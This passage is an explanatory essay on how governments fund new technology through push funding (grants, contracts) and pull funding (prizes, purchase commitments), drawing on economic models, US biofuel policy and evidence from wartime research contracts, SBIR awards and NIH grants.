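# How governments speed up transformative technology with push and pull funding, and the risks of doing so

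## What are push and pull funding?

Push funding and pull funding are the two main ways governments pay for new technology. Push funding pays people to try to solve a problem, through grants, research contracts or the budgets of public laboratories, and they keep the money even if they fail. With pull funding, the government offers a prize or promises to buy a product that does not exist yet, and pays only once someone succeeds. Governments have used one or the other to speed up the development of marine navigation, aircraft, vaccines and spacecraft. They now use both for artificial intelligence (AI), where faster progress may bring dangers sooner as well as benefits.

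The US federal government spends roughly $150 billion a year on research and development (R&D), according to *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms*, a guide for officials by Clancy, Esche and colleagues (2026). Official figures are higher. *Federal R&D Obligations Increased 4.4% in FY 2024*, a bulletin from the government's science statistics office (NCSES), gives a total of $194.2 billion for fiscal year 2024, or $155.0 billion in 2017 prices, half of it for defence. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2025) gives $202.3 billion for the same year, which also covers buildings and equipment.

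Push funding is the default. It is the core model of the National Institutes of Health, which spend roughly $40 billion a year on medical research, according to *The Case for Pull Funding at the National Institutes of Health*, from the Center for Global Development, a think tank. Christopher Snyder, an economist who helped to design a large purchase commitment for vaccines, suggested in Statecraft's *How to Shape a Market* that this is partly because officials find it hard to imagine paying for something that does not exist. Dissanayake and Camps Adrogué (2023), in *The Case for More Pull Financing*, point out that pull funding also requires a budget holder to commit a large sum at the start without knowing when, or whether, it will have to be paid. In the United States, many agencies also had no legal power to run prize competitions until 2010.

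### One test for every payment

The government pays push funding whether or not an attempt at innovation succeeds, and pull funding only if it succeeds. *Push and Pull Funding for Social Innovation* (Sayed and Snyder, 2026) presents a simple model of this distinction. A firm must spend *c* to attempt an innovation and succeeds with probability *p*. The government gives a push payment *R* to every firm that tries and a further pull payment *x* to every firm that succeeds. The firm therefore expects to receive *R* + *px*, and it takes part if that sum covers *c*.

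Suppose an attempt to develop a technology costs $10 million and has a one in five chance of succeeding. A $10 million grant would be enough to persuade a firm to try. Without a grant, the prize would have to be $50 million, since the firm would win it only one time in five. If the firm is indifferent to risk and can borrow freely, the government's expected cost is $10 million either way. But if the attempt fails, the firm bears the loss under the prize, instead of the taxpayer.

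In *Optimal Push, Pull, and Failure Funding for Global Health*, Ridley, Sun and Xu (2025) add a third type, failure funding, in which the funder pays only if the attempt fails. The firm then recovers part of its testing costs, much as it would with a forgivable loan. They also note that a payment due whether the attempt succeeds or fails is effectively push funding paid late.

### The instruments

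The table applies the test to the main instruments. The definitions largely follow the catalogue of fifteen mechanisms that Clancy and colleagues compiled.

| Instrument | What it is | Does the state still owe the money after failure? | Who bears the risk | Who chooses the technical path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project grant | Money for research on a stated question | Yes | State | Researchers propose, the funder selects |
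| Researcher grant | Money for a scientist's broad agenda | Yes | State | The scientist |
| Research contract | Payment for defined work with a budget, timetable and deliverables | Usually, for work done | Mostly the state | The state sets the task, the contractor the details |
| Public laboratory | Research by the state's own staff | Yes | State | The laboratory, within its mission |
| DARPA-type agency | Programme managers run a portfolio of high-risk projects | Yes, for work done | State | The manager, together with the researchers |
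| R&D tax credit | A tax cut that grows with a firm's research spending | Yes, for a share of the cost | Firm and state | The firm |
| Loan or loan guarantee | Cheap credit, or a promise to cover a private lender's loss | The state loses if the borrower cannot repay | Firm and state | The firm |
| Milestone payment | A fixed sum for an agreed intermediate step | Only for steps already shown to work | Firm and state, step by step | The firm, between steps that the state sets |
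| Inducement prize | A reward for reaching a stated goal or for beating rivals | No | Competitors | Competitors |
| Advance market commitment | A binding promise to buy, or top up the price of, a future product that meets set requirements | No | Firms | Firms |
| Per-unit subsidy | A set payment for each unit that a firm makes or sells | No | Firms | Firms |
| Procurement of a new product | A purchase contract with a chosen supplier | No, if payment is due on delivery | Supplier | The supplier, within the state's specification |

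DARPA is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the US military's agency for high-risk research.

Contracts are the hardest to classify as push or pull because so much depends on their terms. Under a cost-plus contract, the government refunds the contractor's costs and adds a fee. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, likened this to a fixed-price contract with an insurance policy attached. In a comment printed with the paper, the economist C. J. Hitch described how the purchase of military aircraft had changed from pull to push. Before the Second World War, the US Army Air Corps announced what sort of aircraft it wanted, and companies built prototypes with their own money. The winner received a production contract, and the others lost what they had spent. By the time Hitch wrote, companies competed with drawings, the winner received a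 development contract, and the government usually refunded even the cost of the drawings. Developing a new aircraft or missile by then cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion, more than any company could risk.

Loans are close to the failure funding that Ridley and colleagues describe. The state pays upfront, but successful borrowers repay the money, so most of the subsidy goes to projects that fail. Milestone payments are pull funding paid in instalments, and a firm keeps what it earned for an early step even if the final product never works. Unlike ordinary procurement, an advance market commitment does not name a supplier. Any firm whose product meets the requirements can collect money in proportion to how much of the product people use.

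The last column of the table is a matter of degree, because push funding can steer researchers but does so less when the call for proposals is broad. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared the publications of scientists who won US energy grants with those of similar scientists who did not. The winners' work moved closer to the topic of the grant. This shift was largest under ARPA-E, the DARPA-type agency for energy, and smaller under the National Science Foundation's general calls.

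### Why a government pays at all

Arrow argues that no firm can keep every gain from its research, which weakens its reason to fund that research alone. Research produces information, which is hard to sell. Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. The first customer can also copy and resell it. Patents solve only part of the problem. Arrow gives the example of discovering that a metal resists high heat. A patent might let the discoverer charge manufacturers who use the metal, but it can hardly let him charge another inventor who hears of the discovery and starts testing related metals.

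Firms also cannot insure against failed research, since an insured firm would have less reason to succeed. And supplying a discovery to a million users costs little more than supplying it to one, so any price high enough to reward the inventor keeps some users away. Arrow concluded that a market economy will spend too little on research, especially basic research, and that government or some other body outside the profit system has to finance part of it. He left open how much that body should spend, and he cited Hitch's view that officials avoid risky projects too. The argument establishes that private spending falls short, but not that any given programme fills the gap well.

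Some benefits have no price, such as the protection a vaccinated child gives the neighbours or the warming a cleaner power station prevents. In other cases, the state is the main buyer. Once a firm has spent its money developing a product, a government that faces no rival buyers can bargain the price down to little more than the cost of production. Sayed and Snyder note that firms which foresee this will not start the research. The government can reassure them by making a binding promise beforehand.

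### What the money adds

Government funding can increase research spending by less than the amount the government pays. Suppose a battery firm plans to spend $60 million on research and then receives a $40 million government grant. The firm cuts its own spending to $40 million, so total spending rises from $60 million to $80 million. The $20 million increase, which would not have happened without the grant, is called additionality. The other $20 million of the grant replaces the firm's own money, which is called crowding out. Crowding out can also happen through higher prices. If $5 million of the increase goes to higher pay for the same scarce engineers, the grant adds only $15 million of research work.

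Suppose this work earns the firm $10 million and brings carmakers and rival battery firms benefits worth $40 million. Those benefits are a spillover, a gain to people who neither did the research nor paid for it. The firm would not spend $15 million on work that earns it only $10 million, even though the work is worth $50 million in total.

Pull funding can also reward work that firms would have done without it. A prize for a battery adds nothing if the firm would have finished the battery by the same date anyway. Clancy and colleagues warn that a tax credit more generous than those abroad may simply pay firms to relocate research they would have done anyway.

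### Transformative technology and four kinds of acceleration

A technology is transformative when it changes what many industries, or whole societies, can do, as electricity and the computer did. Arrow's paper gives a reason to expect markets to neglect such inventions in particular. Suppose a competitive industry makes a good for $10 a unit. An inventor who cuts the cost to $9 can charge a royalty of at most $1, because firms can always go back to the old method. The price stays at $10 and the inventor captures the whole gain. If the invention cuts the cost to $2, the inventor may earn most by letting the price fall to $7 and taking $5 a unit. Buyers then save $3 a unit, which the inventor doesn't capture. Because the more radical invention leaves more of its value with other people, its inventor may be unable to recover the cost of the project even when the benefits to society exceed that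 cost. Arrow offered this argument tentatively, and the model covers only inventions that lower costs.

To say that public money accelerated a technology can mean four things. First, the money may have let work start earlier, as when a grant pays for research that no firm would yet fund. Second, it may have paid for more attempts in parallel. If each team has an independent 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of five teams succeeds is 67 per cent. But as Clancy and colleagues point out, teams that rely on the same scientific assumption tend to fail together, so five of them may be little more likely to produce a success than one. Arrow favoured starting with a wide variety of studies and dropping the weaker ones as results came in.

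Public money may also speed up each attempt, through more staff, better equipment or shorter waits. In medicine, a drug usually takes 6 to 12 years to complete its scientific and regulatory procedures, according to *Policy instruments (non-price) for medical innovation* (Mestre-Ferrandiz, Shaw and colleagues, 2022), a World Health Organization report for the Oslo Medicines Initiative. The report lists faster regulatory review and early advice on clinical trials among the ways to shorten this time.

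Finally, funding may help a product that already works spread faster. Snyder told Statecraft that companies would probably have developed the pneumococcal vaccine he worked on without the purchase commitment, because they could sell it profitably in rich countries; the open question was how much sooner the commitment got it to poor ones. Evidence of faster spread cannot show that the same kind of funding would make an invention arrive earlier.

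### Is the division too crude?

Mestre-Ferrandiz and colleagues think that the debate on medical innovation has relied on push and pull for too long. They reviewed about a hundred publications and identified 18 families of policy instrument, excluding those that work through prices. They classify each family by its aim (invention, the innovation system as a whole or a social mission), its means (regulation, money or voluntary persuasion) and its target (producers, users or the coordination between them). The scheme includes instruments that are not payments, such as open sharing of research data and quicker drug approval. They concede that "push" and "pull" were among their search terms, which partly explains why the two words dominated what they found.

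The objection is right that push and pull are not a complete list of what governments can do, but it has less force against the test of who pays for failure. Mestre-Ferrandiz and colleagues equate push with the supply side and pull with the demand side, which makes a prize hard to classify because the money goes to a producer but only for a result. Under the failure test, a prize is pull funding because the producer bears the loss if the work fails. The test applies to individual payments, so a programme can contain several kinds, as most do. In Sayed and Snyder's model, the cheapest scheme nearly always includes some pull funding, and under many conditions some push as well. American and European laws on medicines for rare diseases each combine several of the 18 families.

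## When should a government pay for the attempt, and when for the result?

Paying for results works best when a government can say in advance what it wants but doesn't know which firms can deliver it. Paying for attempts works best when the goal is vague, when nearly every capable firm has to take part, or when firms can't wait years for their money. These rules rest mostly on economic models, which disagree on some points. An American law that used one instrument on two fuels provides a partial test.

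### Which firms each payment attracts

In Sayed and Snyder's model, from a preliminary draft, a firm with success chance *p* enters if the push payment *R*, plus *p* times the pull payment *x*, covers its cost *c*. Each firm knows its own *p* and *c*, but the government knows only how these vary across firms and makes every firm the same offer. It wants to reach a given probability of at least one success at the lowest expected cost.

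With push funding alone, a firm enters if the grant, *R*, is at least its cost, *c*. Low-cost projects therefore enter even if they are unlikely to succeed, while promising ones stay out if they cost more than the grant. With pull funding alone, a firm enters if the prize, *x*, is at least *c*/*p*, its cost divided by its chance of success. For example, a firm with a cost of 0.3 and a 10 per cent chance of success would take a grant of 0.4 but ignore a prize of 0.6, which is worth only 0.06 to it. A firm with a cost of 0.5 and a 90 per cent chance would turn down the same grant, which would not cover its costs, but compete for the prize, which is worth 0.54 to it.

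Now suppose that firms' costs and chances of success are independent and that each is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The government wants each potential entrant to have a 0.2 chance of both entering and succeeding. A grant of 0.4 attracts 40 per cent of firms, and half of those succeed. It costs 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 per potential entrant. A prize of 0.6 attracts 30 per cent of firms, but two-thirds of them succeed. The government pays only for successes, so the prize costs an average of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 per potential entrant, a quarter less than the grant.

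| Success chance needed per firm | Offer | Firms that try | Average success chance of those firms | Expected payment per firm | Part of the payment that is profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Grant of 0.4 | 40% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | Prize of 0.6 | 30% | 67% | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 0.45 | Grant of 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 0.45 | Prize of 1.83 | 73% | 62% | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | Grant of 0.48 and prize of 0.69 | 80% | 56% | 0.69 | 0.36 |

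A grant becomes cheaper than a prize when the government needs almost every firm to try. If all of them did, the success chance per firm would be 0.5, the average. A grant of 1 is enough to get every firm to try. No prize can do this, because a firm with almost no chance of winning will stay out however large the prize is. As the target approaches 0.5, the cost of a prize grows without limit. At a target of 0.45, as the table shows, firms spend less on research under the prize than under the grant but keep more profit, because a firm with low research costs and a high chance of success collects far more than it needed to take part.

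In this example, push funding becomes cheaper than pull funding only when the government needs each potential entrant to have more than about a 0.448 chance of success, which requires 90 per cent of firms to try. That can happen if the field is small and failure would have very serious consequences. To be 95 per cent sure of at least one success, a government with five potential entrants needs each to have a 0.45 chance, so a pure grant is slightly cheaper than a pure prize. With twenty potential entrants, each needs only a 0.14 chance, and the prize is cheaper by a quarter.

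Even at 0.45, the combination in the last row costs less than either payment alone. Sayed and Snyder prove that the cheapest scheme nearly always includes some pull. A government that offers only grants could raise the grant by $1 or add a $2 prize for success. The two options cost the same, because the average firm succeeds half the time, and they attract the same number of new firms. But the prize is worth more to firms with better chances, so the new firms it attracts succeed two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time for those the larger grant attracts. The prize loses this advantage only if all firms have the same chance of success.

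The case for adding push funding to a prize depends more on how costs vary. In the example, a prize alone is cheapest until it reaches 1, the highest cost of any firm. Beyond that point, every firm certain to succeed has already entered, so a larger prize mostly overpays firms that would have entered anyway. A grant brings in the remaining firms more cheaply. If costs instead follow an exponential distribution, in which expensive projects become steadily rarer, some push funding always helps.

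Sayed and Snyder assume that the innovation has no commercial market, that the government can describe it in advance, and that everyone keeps to the contract. They note that the case for pull funding would be stronger if grant recipients were dishonest, and the case for push funding would be stronger if firms were short of cash.

### What the government has to know

Officials can rarely estimate how costs and chances of success vary across firms. Clancy and colleagues therefore start with three questions officials can ask themselves: whether they can state the problem they want people to work on, whether they can specify a solution precisely enough to verify it, and whether they can identify the teams most able to do the work.

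| State the problem? | Specify a solution? | Identify capable teams? | Instruments that make most use of this knowledge | Other workable instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not applicable | No | R&D tax credit, field building | None |
| No | Not applicable | Yes | Researcher grant, public laboratory with an open agenda | Tax credit, field building |
| Yes | No | No | Prize for the best entry | Tax credit, field building |
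| Yes | No | Yes | DARPA-type programme, research contract, joint venture | Tax credit, field building, researcher grant, public laboratory |
| Yes | Yes | No | Prize for a set target, milestone payments, advance market commitment, per-unit subsidy | Tax credit, field building, prize for the best entry |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Procurement contract, project grant, loan | All of the above |

Field building means training researchers and creating shared resources for a whole discipline.

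A research grant can have a goal as broad as "improve pandemic preparedness", but a prize needs a more precise one, such as a vaccine that is at least 75 per cent effective against two genera of coronavirus. Clancy and colleagues, who give both examples, also point to the safety of AI systems as a problem that is easy to state but whose solution nobody can yet specify. Officials can get help judging the teams by holding an auction, calling for proposals or asking a panel of experts. If these methods give a reliable signal, a direct contract avoids paying firms for the risk of losing a competition. Otherwise, an open prize lets firms judge their own chances, as in Sayed and Snyder's model.

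Parts of the table are open to question. Clancy and colleagues write that stating a problem precisely makes project grants possible, but their table lists these grants only where officials can also specify a solution, which they can rarely do in basic research. The fourth row no longer lists the prize for the best entry, although knowing more about the teams does not make such a prize harder to run. Clancy and colleagues treat the table as a starting point, since each answer is a matter of degree.

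A government that cannot state the problem might also reward discoveries after they are made. *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2022) models a researcher who chooses which question to study. Questions are easier to answer when they are close to what people already know. Lower research costs encourage researchers to try somewhat harder questions. But even if research cost nothing, they would not choose the most distant questions, whose answers bring little immediate benefit and become valuable only when later researchers fill the gap between them and existing knowledge. To encourage work on those questions, a funder has to offer rewards that are more likely to go to difficult discoveries. Carnehl and Schneider find this worthwhile only if the funder is patient and research is neither very cheap nor very expensive.

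### One mandate, two fuels

Clancy and colleagues use American biofuel policy to show that an instrument can suit one technology and fail with another. The Renewable Fuel Standard requires refiners and fuel importers to hand in credits each year for a set volume of biofuel. Each gallon of qualifying fuel creates credits they can buy. The policy therefore works like pull funding, except that fuel companies pay instead of the state. According to Choices' *Technology Forcing and Associated Costs and Benefits of Cellulosic Ethanol*, the 2007 version of the law set 2022 targets of 15 billion gallons of conventional ethanol, made mostly from corn, and 16 billion gallons of cellulosic ethanol, made from the fibrous parts of plants.

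According to Clancy and colleagues, corn ethanol met its schedule through 2022, but cellulosic fuel fell behind immediately. The law called for 100 million gallons of cellulosic fuel in 2010 and 1 billion in 2013, but the final requirements were 6.5 million and 0.8 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2026). Clancy and colleagues attribute the difference to the state of each technology in 2007. Producers already knew how to make corn ethanol at scale and needed only customers, while cellulosic ethanol still needed scientific and engineering advances that guaranteed demand did not produce in time.

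The explanation is plausible, but it does not follow from the three questions. In 2007 officials could state the problem and specify the solution for both fuels, since a gallon of ethanol is easy to measure whatever plant it comes from. According to the table, a payment per gallon therefore suited both. Clancy and colleagues say that the first two questions already take account of how mature a technology is, but here officials could specify the product precisely even though the process for making it was immature. The fuels differed in how much uncertain research a firm had to finance before it could sell anything. Clancy and colleagues consider this only at a later stage of their framework.

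The comparison is not a clean experiment either, because biofuels missed their targets for several reasons. The Congressional Research Service lists poor infrastructure, limited federal help and the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) slow approval of new production methods among them. Later volumes don't show that cellulosic ethanol caught up, because in 2014 EPA extended the cellulosic category to fuels that had not originally qualified, as Powell (2018) notes in *Effectiveness of the Renewable Fuel Standard in Sparking Innovation*.

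A mandate may also be a weak incentive for major advances. In *Mandates and the Incentives for Innovation*, Clancy (2014) compared a mandate with a carbon tax in a model of research by private firms. The mandate gave firms a relatively strong incentive to pursue small improvements but a relatively weak one to pursue large ones. One likely reason is that a mandate fixes the quantity sold, so a much cheaper fuel gains few extra customers. A later version, *Mandates and the Incentive for Environmental Innovation*, found that mandates could still do better than no policy.

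### When the buyer backs out

The biofuel law also weakened the incentive it created. It directs the EPA to cut the cellulosic requirement when projected production falls short (EPA, 2024). Without these cuts, a shortage would have raised the price of credits and made the first successful factory more profitable. The cuts protected refiners from having to buy fuel that did not exist, but removed much of that extra profit.

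Investors still cannot be sure how large the requirement will be. The refiners' trade association expected 2023 production of about 759 million gallons, short of the required 840 million, and asked EPA for a cut (AFPM, 2023). EPA refused, but it then made partial cuts to the 2024 requirement (EPA, 2025) and to the 2025 requirement.

Once a firm has spent its money, a buyer may pay less, a risk economists call hold-up. A binding promise removes that risk only if its terms are clear. Clancy and colleagues point out that if the terms are vague, officials can claim that the product falls short, and a court may struggle to decide otherwise. Firms that fear this will demand a larger reward. Suppose a $50 million prize would be just enough to persuade a firm to try if it were sure a deserving winner would be paid. If the firm instead fears a one in four chance that the government will refuse to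 pay, the prize has to be about $67 million. If that fear is unfounded, taxpayers spend a third more than necessary.

American budget rules make such promises harder to keep, because Congress usually sets a deadline for an agency to use its money, and a purchase commitment may not pay out for many years. Clancy and colleagues suggest placing the money with an outside fund holder or choosing an instrument that pays within the budget period. Officials may also find a prize politically difficult to defend, because it may produce no visible activity until someone succeeds, even if firms are working hard to win it.

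How a government divides prize money among winners affects how much it must set aside. Suppose five firms each have a 0.2 chance of entering and succeeding, and the government offers a prize of 0.6 for every success. It expects to pay 0.6 in total, but it must be able to pay 3 in case all five succeed. Sayed and Snyder show that a single pot, shared equally among the winners, needs the smallest reserve. In this example, a pot of 0.89 gives firms the same expected reward. A lone winner takes the whole pot, which makes up for the smaller shares when several firms win.

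A shared pot limits what the government pays if several teams succeed, but the teams still duplicate work. In the same example, the chance of at least one success is 67 per cent and the chance of two or more is 26 per cent. Some duplication is necessary for a better chance of success, and a second vaccine or battery may be useful too. But teams competing for a prize also have reason to hide useful results from each other. Clancy and colleagues recommend managed programmes or joint ventures when teams could progress faster by sharing what they learn.

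### The cost of waiting

A prize also makes firms finance the work until it succeeds, and firms generally pay more for capital than governments do. Suppose the earlier project, which costs $10 million and has a one in five chance of success, takes five years. If the firm's investors want a return of 12 per cent a year, they need to expect $17.6 million at the end, so the prize has to be $88 million instead of $50 million. If the government can borrow at 4 per cent, an expected payment of $17.6 million in five years is equivalent to $14.5 million today, compared with $10 million for a grant.

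That difference reverses the earlier comparison. With the same interest rates and delay, the prize costs 0.17 per firm instead of 0.12, while the grant still costs 0.16. The prize is cheaper only if the result arrives within about four years.

Milestone payments reduce the cost of waiting. Suppose the firm in the $10 million project has an even chance of producing a working prototype after two years, and the government pays $10 million if it does. The final prize can then be smaller, and the government's total expected cost falls from $14.5 million to $13.3 million in today's money.

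Some firms cannot raise money for the attempt on reasonable terms. Clancy and colleagues warn that a prize may exclude the teams with the best ideas and lower the chance of success, even though the remaining teams work harder. But a large enough reward can attract investors. Under American law, a firm that develops a drug for a tropical disease can earn a voucher for faster review of another drug, and can sell the voucher. Ridley and colleagues report that vouchers have sold for more than $100 million. One small developer, Medicines Development for Global Health, used the prospect of a voucher to raise private money for a drug against river blindness.

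### Hidden effort and hidden ability

A government that pays in advance takes a different risk, because the recipient may not do the work. In the 1980s, the US Agency for International Development put $60 million into research on a malaria vaccine, and some of the researchers diverted their grants. Prosecutors charged them with theft and conspiracy, and the project's director pleaded guilty to offences that included taking kickbacks. Lesser failures are harder to prove. Ridley and colleagues mention firms that assign weaker staff to a clinical trial or recruit too few patients, then blame local conditions.

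In their model, a bigger grant does not solve this problem, because the firm keeps the grant whether or not it does the work. A firm that shirks is certain to fail but saves part of the cost of the attempt, so it will do the work only if its expected reward from success is at least as large as that saving.

Suppose the firm could save $6 million of the $10 million cost by shirking, and its chance of success is again one in five. The reward for success must then be at least $30 million. A $4 million grant covers the costs the firm cannot avoid, and the two payments together are just enough to make it worthwhile for the firm to enter and do the work. If the result takes five years, the prize must rise to $53 million at the interest rates used above. The grant and prize together then cost the government $12.7 million in today's money, compared with $14.5 million for a prize alone.

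Ridley and colleagues applied the full model to diseases that mostly affect poor countries. For malaria, dengue and several other tropical diseases, they recommend a large reward for success and a smaller grant. They estimate that a reward of about $2 billion is justified for a malaria drug. For hepatitis B, they recommend grants alone. Funders currently rely almost entirely on grants for all of these diseases. The recommendations assume that the funder knows what a trial will cost, which is reasonable when the funder is an experienced health foundation but less so when the technology is new.

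Economists disagree more about what to do when the government does not know how able researchers are. Sayed and Snyder favour prizes because they attract the firms most likely to succeed. Rietzke's *Push or Pull* (2015) nearly concludes the opposite. In his model, if the government can check all of a researcher's spending but does not know the researcher's ability, the best scheme uses only a grant. A prize overpays the ablest researchers, who would have accepted less. The government can identify them more cheaply by offering larger grants to researchers who agree to invest more of their own money, which those with poor prospects will not want to do. When the model instead assumes that the government knows ability but cannot observe effort, a prize is generally best.

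The two models differ in what the government can do. In Sayed and Snyder's model, the government makes one offer to everybody and cannot ask for a matching contribution, so a prize is the only way to sort good firms from bad. In Rietzke's, it can verify purchases such as laboratory equipment and set a different grant for each level of investment. Prizes therefore have less of an advantage where officials can audit spending and applicants have their own money to invest.

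### Rewards for the wrong thing

Competitors for a prize work on whatever its rules reward. Suppose a government offers a prize for a battery that stores twice as much energy per kilogram. An engineer can spend the next month raising the battery's capacity or reducing its risk of fire, but only raising its capacity helps win the prize. A larger prize would give the engineer more reason to put capacity ahead of safety.

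In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a stronger reward for the measurable ones draws effort away from the rest. When the neglected tasks matter enough, the employer may do best to pay a fixed wage, provided that the worker will put some effort into the job without a bonus. A grant to a conscientious researcher resembles that fixed wage, so governments have a reason to use push funding even if firms have plenty of capital and trust the government to pay.

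A government can also improve the rules, for example by requiring each battery to pass a fire test. But this helps only if the test is a good guide to how batteries behave in use. Otherwise, competitors will design batteries that pass the test and still catch fire.

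## How much do grants and research contracts speed up a technology?

The best studies of push funding find that it leads to more patents, more private investment and, after about a decade, higher productivity. None measures how many years sooner a technology arrived. Their main difficulty is working out what would have happened without the money, because governments tend to fund promising fields and capable firms, which might have done well anyway.

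### A wartime surge

In June 1940 President Roosevelt set up a committee of scientists to develop new weapons, and a year later he expanded it into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). Before the war, the federal government had paid for very little research outside agriculture. OSRD signed 2,254 contracts, worth more than $9 billion in 2022 prices, with 461 firms, universities and other contractors. The money went into radar, mass-produced penicillin, rockets, malaria treatments and early work on the atomic bomb. At the height of the war, the government was funding the research behind nearly one in eight US patents, more than five times the pre-war share.

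Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, used these contracts to study the long-run effects of a burst of push funding. They defined a cluster as one technology in one county, and calculated what share of each cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 came from OSRD research. They then compared patenting from 1930 to 1970 in clusters with high and low shares. The two groups followed the same trend until 1940. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than clusters without OSRD patents, and this effect had grown by about half since 1960.

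Middlesex County in Massachusetts, where the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the main radar laboratory, is the extreme case. Its communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during World War II and then fell back to their prewar level. By 1965 they had risen to more than ten times that level.

Gross and Sampat conclude that OSRD's contracts created local concentrations of skilled people, firms and laboratories, which then attracted more of the same. New firms started up in the funded clusters, and existing firms moved research there from elsewhere. Most of the later growth did not come from OSRD's own contractors or from patents that cited its inventions. Growth was also similar in clusters that received a lot of government money after the war and those that received little.

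Some of that growth came at the expense of other places. Patenting declined after the war in clusters with little OSRD funding, so the gap between clusters overstates what the country gained. An international comparison suggests the country still gained overall. In the most heavily funded technologies, patenting rose over 50 per cent more in the United States than in Britain and France, after allowing for general differences between the countries.

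One objection is that OSRD may have picked technologies that were about to grow quickly anyway. Gross and Sampat reply that it chose projects for their use in the war, and gave advanced rockets a low priority because they looked like weapons for a later war. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because electronics may have been useful to the military for the same reasons that it later sold well. The effect was also confined to counties already in the top 5 per cent for patenting in the 1930s, and most of it was in electrical technology. The contracts strengthened existing research centres, but there is no sign that they could have created new ones.

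### Firms on either side of the award line

Small grants allow a cleaner comparison. Eleven US agencies must spend part of their research budgets on small firms through the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme. At the Department of Energy, officials rank the applicants in each competition without knowing how many grants a separate office will decide to award. The average competition has 11 applicants and 1.7 awards. The lowest-ranked winner and the highest-ranked loser should therefore be similar, and the grant is the most likely cause of any later difference between them. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

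In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) used it to show that a first award roughly doubles a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, which is investment in young companies with high growth potential. In an earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), the chance rose from 10 to 19 per cent, and more than two-thirds of the effect came within two years. The chance that a firm earned any revenue rose from 52 to 63 per cent. A first award was worth $150,000, so the government spent about $1.7 million for each additional firm that raised venture capital.

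The grants seem to work by paying for a prototype. Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that generates electricity from ocean waves, won its first award in May 2011 for engineering and prototype tests. It raised $1.6 million from investors that November, and its chief executive credited the tests. The awards were of little use to investors as a seal of approval, since Howell found that the officials' rankings did not predict which firms would succeed. Santoleri et al. tested the effect of approval alone by studying European grants for small firms. Some firms received a quality label without any money, and their performance did not improve.

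A second award, worth up to $1 million, achieved much less. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary of her research, Howell reports no measurable effect except a small rise in patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. The larger grant went to a weaker group of firms, because almost 40 per cent of first-stage winners never applied for it, and a disproportionate number of these had already found venture capital.

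Awards also helped firms less if they had won before. In *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, Howell (2019) found that a first award increased a firm's citation-weighted patents by about 250 per cent, but that the effect shrank by 20 per cent for each previous award. The money appears to crowd out private investment among larger firms that win many awards.

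These results apply to firms near the cutoff for an award. They do not show that the programme increased total investment in energy technology, because an investor who backs a winner may have less to invest in other firms. Howell found no sign that winners harmed losing firms in the same competition, but she did not test the effect on firms outside the programme.

### Open and specified topics

In its conventional SBIR competitions, the US Air Force asks for something specific, such as a durable replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. After 2018 it added open competitions, in which firms can propose anything they think the Air Force needs. In *Opening Up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues compared firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost in both kinds of competition.

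Winning an open competition increased a firm's chance of later getting venture capital by 5.4 percentage points, or 68 per cent of the average for open applicants, according to a Cato Institute brief on the study (2022). Winning also made firms more likely to patent and made the military more likely to adopt their technology. Winning a conventional competition had no measurable effect on any of these outcomes, both after 2018 and between 2003 and 2017.

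Open competitions attracted more firms that resembled start-ups and had never worked for the military, which explains part of the difference. But open awards also helped more than conventional ones among firms that applied to both kinds of competition, and conventional awards worked better when their topics were less specific. These results fit the earlier rule that a government should specify a solution only when it knows what it wants. Still, a conventional project may solve a narrow problem without leading to a patent or another contract, so counting patents and contracts may undervalue it.

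### From medical grants to private patents

Basic research is harder to evaluate, because its results may turn up years later in a treatment for a different disease. To trace such results, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) linked grants that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) made between 1980 and 2005 to the articles that acknowledged them, and those articles to the patents that cited them, in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*.

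Azoulay and colleagues used a quirk in the NIH's rules to separate the effect of money from the promise of a field. Committees organised by scientific field rank the applications. Institutes organised by disease then fund them in order of their rank within each committee, until the money runs out. Suppose the cancer institute has ten applications close to its cut-off, five on cell signalling and five on tumour physiology, each for $2 million, and enough money for five. If funding near the cut-off is random, each field would expect 2.5 grants. If cell signalling wins two and tumour physiology three, tumour physiology has received $1 million more than expected and cell signalling $1 million less. This can happen even when reviewers gave both sets of applications the same average score. Azoulay and colleagues compared later patenting in the lucky and unlucky fields.

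An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a field led to 2.7 more patents by private firms, or one for every $3.7 million. The estimate covers all private patents in the same scientific area, including those that cite no NIH research, so it already allows for crowding out, where grants replace work that firms would have paid for themselves. About half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address.

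The benefits came slowly. Only 20 per cent of the grants awarded between 1980 and 1985 produced research that was cited in a patent within ten years. For grants from the early 1990s, the figure was on track to reach almost 40 per cent, though part of the increase may be because firms had begun to patent earlier in development. Even after twenty years, fewer than 5 per cent of grants had produced research cited in a patent on an approved drug.

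### Private spending and productivity

Government research can also change how much firms themselves spend on research. *The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) compared industries across the mostly rich countries of the OECD, and individual firms in France. Governments may subsidise industries that are already growing, so the paper used predicted changes in defence research, which are less likely to depend on an industry's commercial prospects.

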